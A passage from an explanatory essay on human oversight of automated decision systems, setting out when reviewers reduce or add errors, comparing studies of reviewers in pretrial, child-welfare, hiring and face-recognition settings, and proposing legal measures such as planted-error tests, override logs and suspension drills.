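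All these experiments except the Allegheny study used artificial conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most of the evidence on human oversight comes from such conditions, and that other work in the field is largely conceptual. In real work, people may be more careful because a child's safety depends on them, or less careful because they are reviewing their 200th file of the week.

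### When a reviewer improves a decision

A reviewer can correct the software's errors but can also reverse its correct decisions. Suppose that a share e of the software's decisions is wrong, and that the reviewer reverses a share w of the wrong ones and a share r of the right ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × w > (1 − e) × r

If the software is wrong 40% of the time, a reviewer reduces errors only if she is more than 1.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who reduces errors in the first case can therefore increase them in the second.

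The volunteers in the face-recognition experiment rejected 79% of the hardest false matches, but also failed to confirm 33% of the genuine ones. At those rates, human review reduces errors only if more than 29% of the matches are false. Most of these volunteers would probably do better in practice, because the experiment used the least similar genuine pairs.

When some errors are much worse than others, they need to be weighed as well as counted. If one wrongful arrest is as bad as 100 needless extra checks, the same reviewers are worthwhile once about 0.4% of the matches are false. In a fraud system, a reviewer who often lets real fraud through may still be worth having if she also stops many false accusations.

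The formula gives Green's argument some support. Reviewers help most where the software is worst, and in those cases it would often be better to repair or abandon the software. But some errors, like the fault in Allegheny County, appear only after a system is in use, and a reviewer can limit the harm until the software is repaired.

The differences between the studies have several causes, and information is probably the most important.

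| Reviewers | What they knew that the software didn't | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, pretrial risk | The defendant's race and gender | A short tutorial | Less accurate than the software alone |
| Child-welfare screeners | The call and the correct records | Trained before the score existed | Corrected many understated scores |
| HR and banking staff | Nothing about the applicants beyond what the generic AI used | Professional experience and a warning | Did not correct the discrimination |
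| Untrained face reviewers | Details of the faces that the software may ignore | None | Caught 79–91% of false matches |

Time alone explains little about whether a reviewer helps. The face reviewers had no time limit, but most finished all 12 pairs within ten minutes, and more time would not have given Green and Chen's participants any new facts. Time matters when reviewers have something to look up, as in the child-welfare records. A doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds has no time to use any information.

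Training can't replace information either. The HR and banking staff had professional experience, but it didn't tell them anything about the particular applicants.

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software, but having it doesn't improve their judgment. Participants in the laboratory studies could freely disagree with the software, and some made the results worse. The screeners needed permission to drop flagged calls but still dropped about a third of them. A reviewer who depends on her employer's approval may have less freedom in practice than either group.

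### What a law could measure

Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A law based on this idea would require oversight to reduce harm, instead of requiring a person to sign off on the decision.

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. Green notes that some European guidance treats a reviewer who almost always agrees with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a minimum override rate would be a mistake, because an agency could meet it by reversing good decisions. It would be more useful to record each override and its reason, and later check whether the override was right. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes questions about how employers log overrides and whether they use them to improve the system.

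Planting errors is a more direct way to test reviewers. Researchers argue in The Parliament Magazine that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

A test with planted errors doesn't need many cases. If a team catches half of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is enough to distinguish it from a team that catches 90%. The test also needs correct cases, because otherwise a team that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted errors should include both faults in the rules and mistakes in individual files. For example, a Robodebt clerk might have noticed a misspelt name but still wrongly billed a woman who had lost her job halfway through the year.

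Appeals show which errors reviewers missed, but only among people who appeal. A law could require independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of the other decisions and publish the results alongside those of the appeals. It could also require an agency that loses an appeal over its method to correct every similar case. Under that rule, the 2017 tribunal decision against Robodebt's income averaging would have required the agency to correct other debts calculated the same way.

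Someone also needs the power to suspend the system. A regulator could test this by reporting a serious fault in an unannounced drill and timing how long the organisation takes to stop making decisions. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but the Act doesn't set an error rate at which they must do so.
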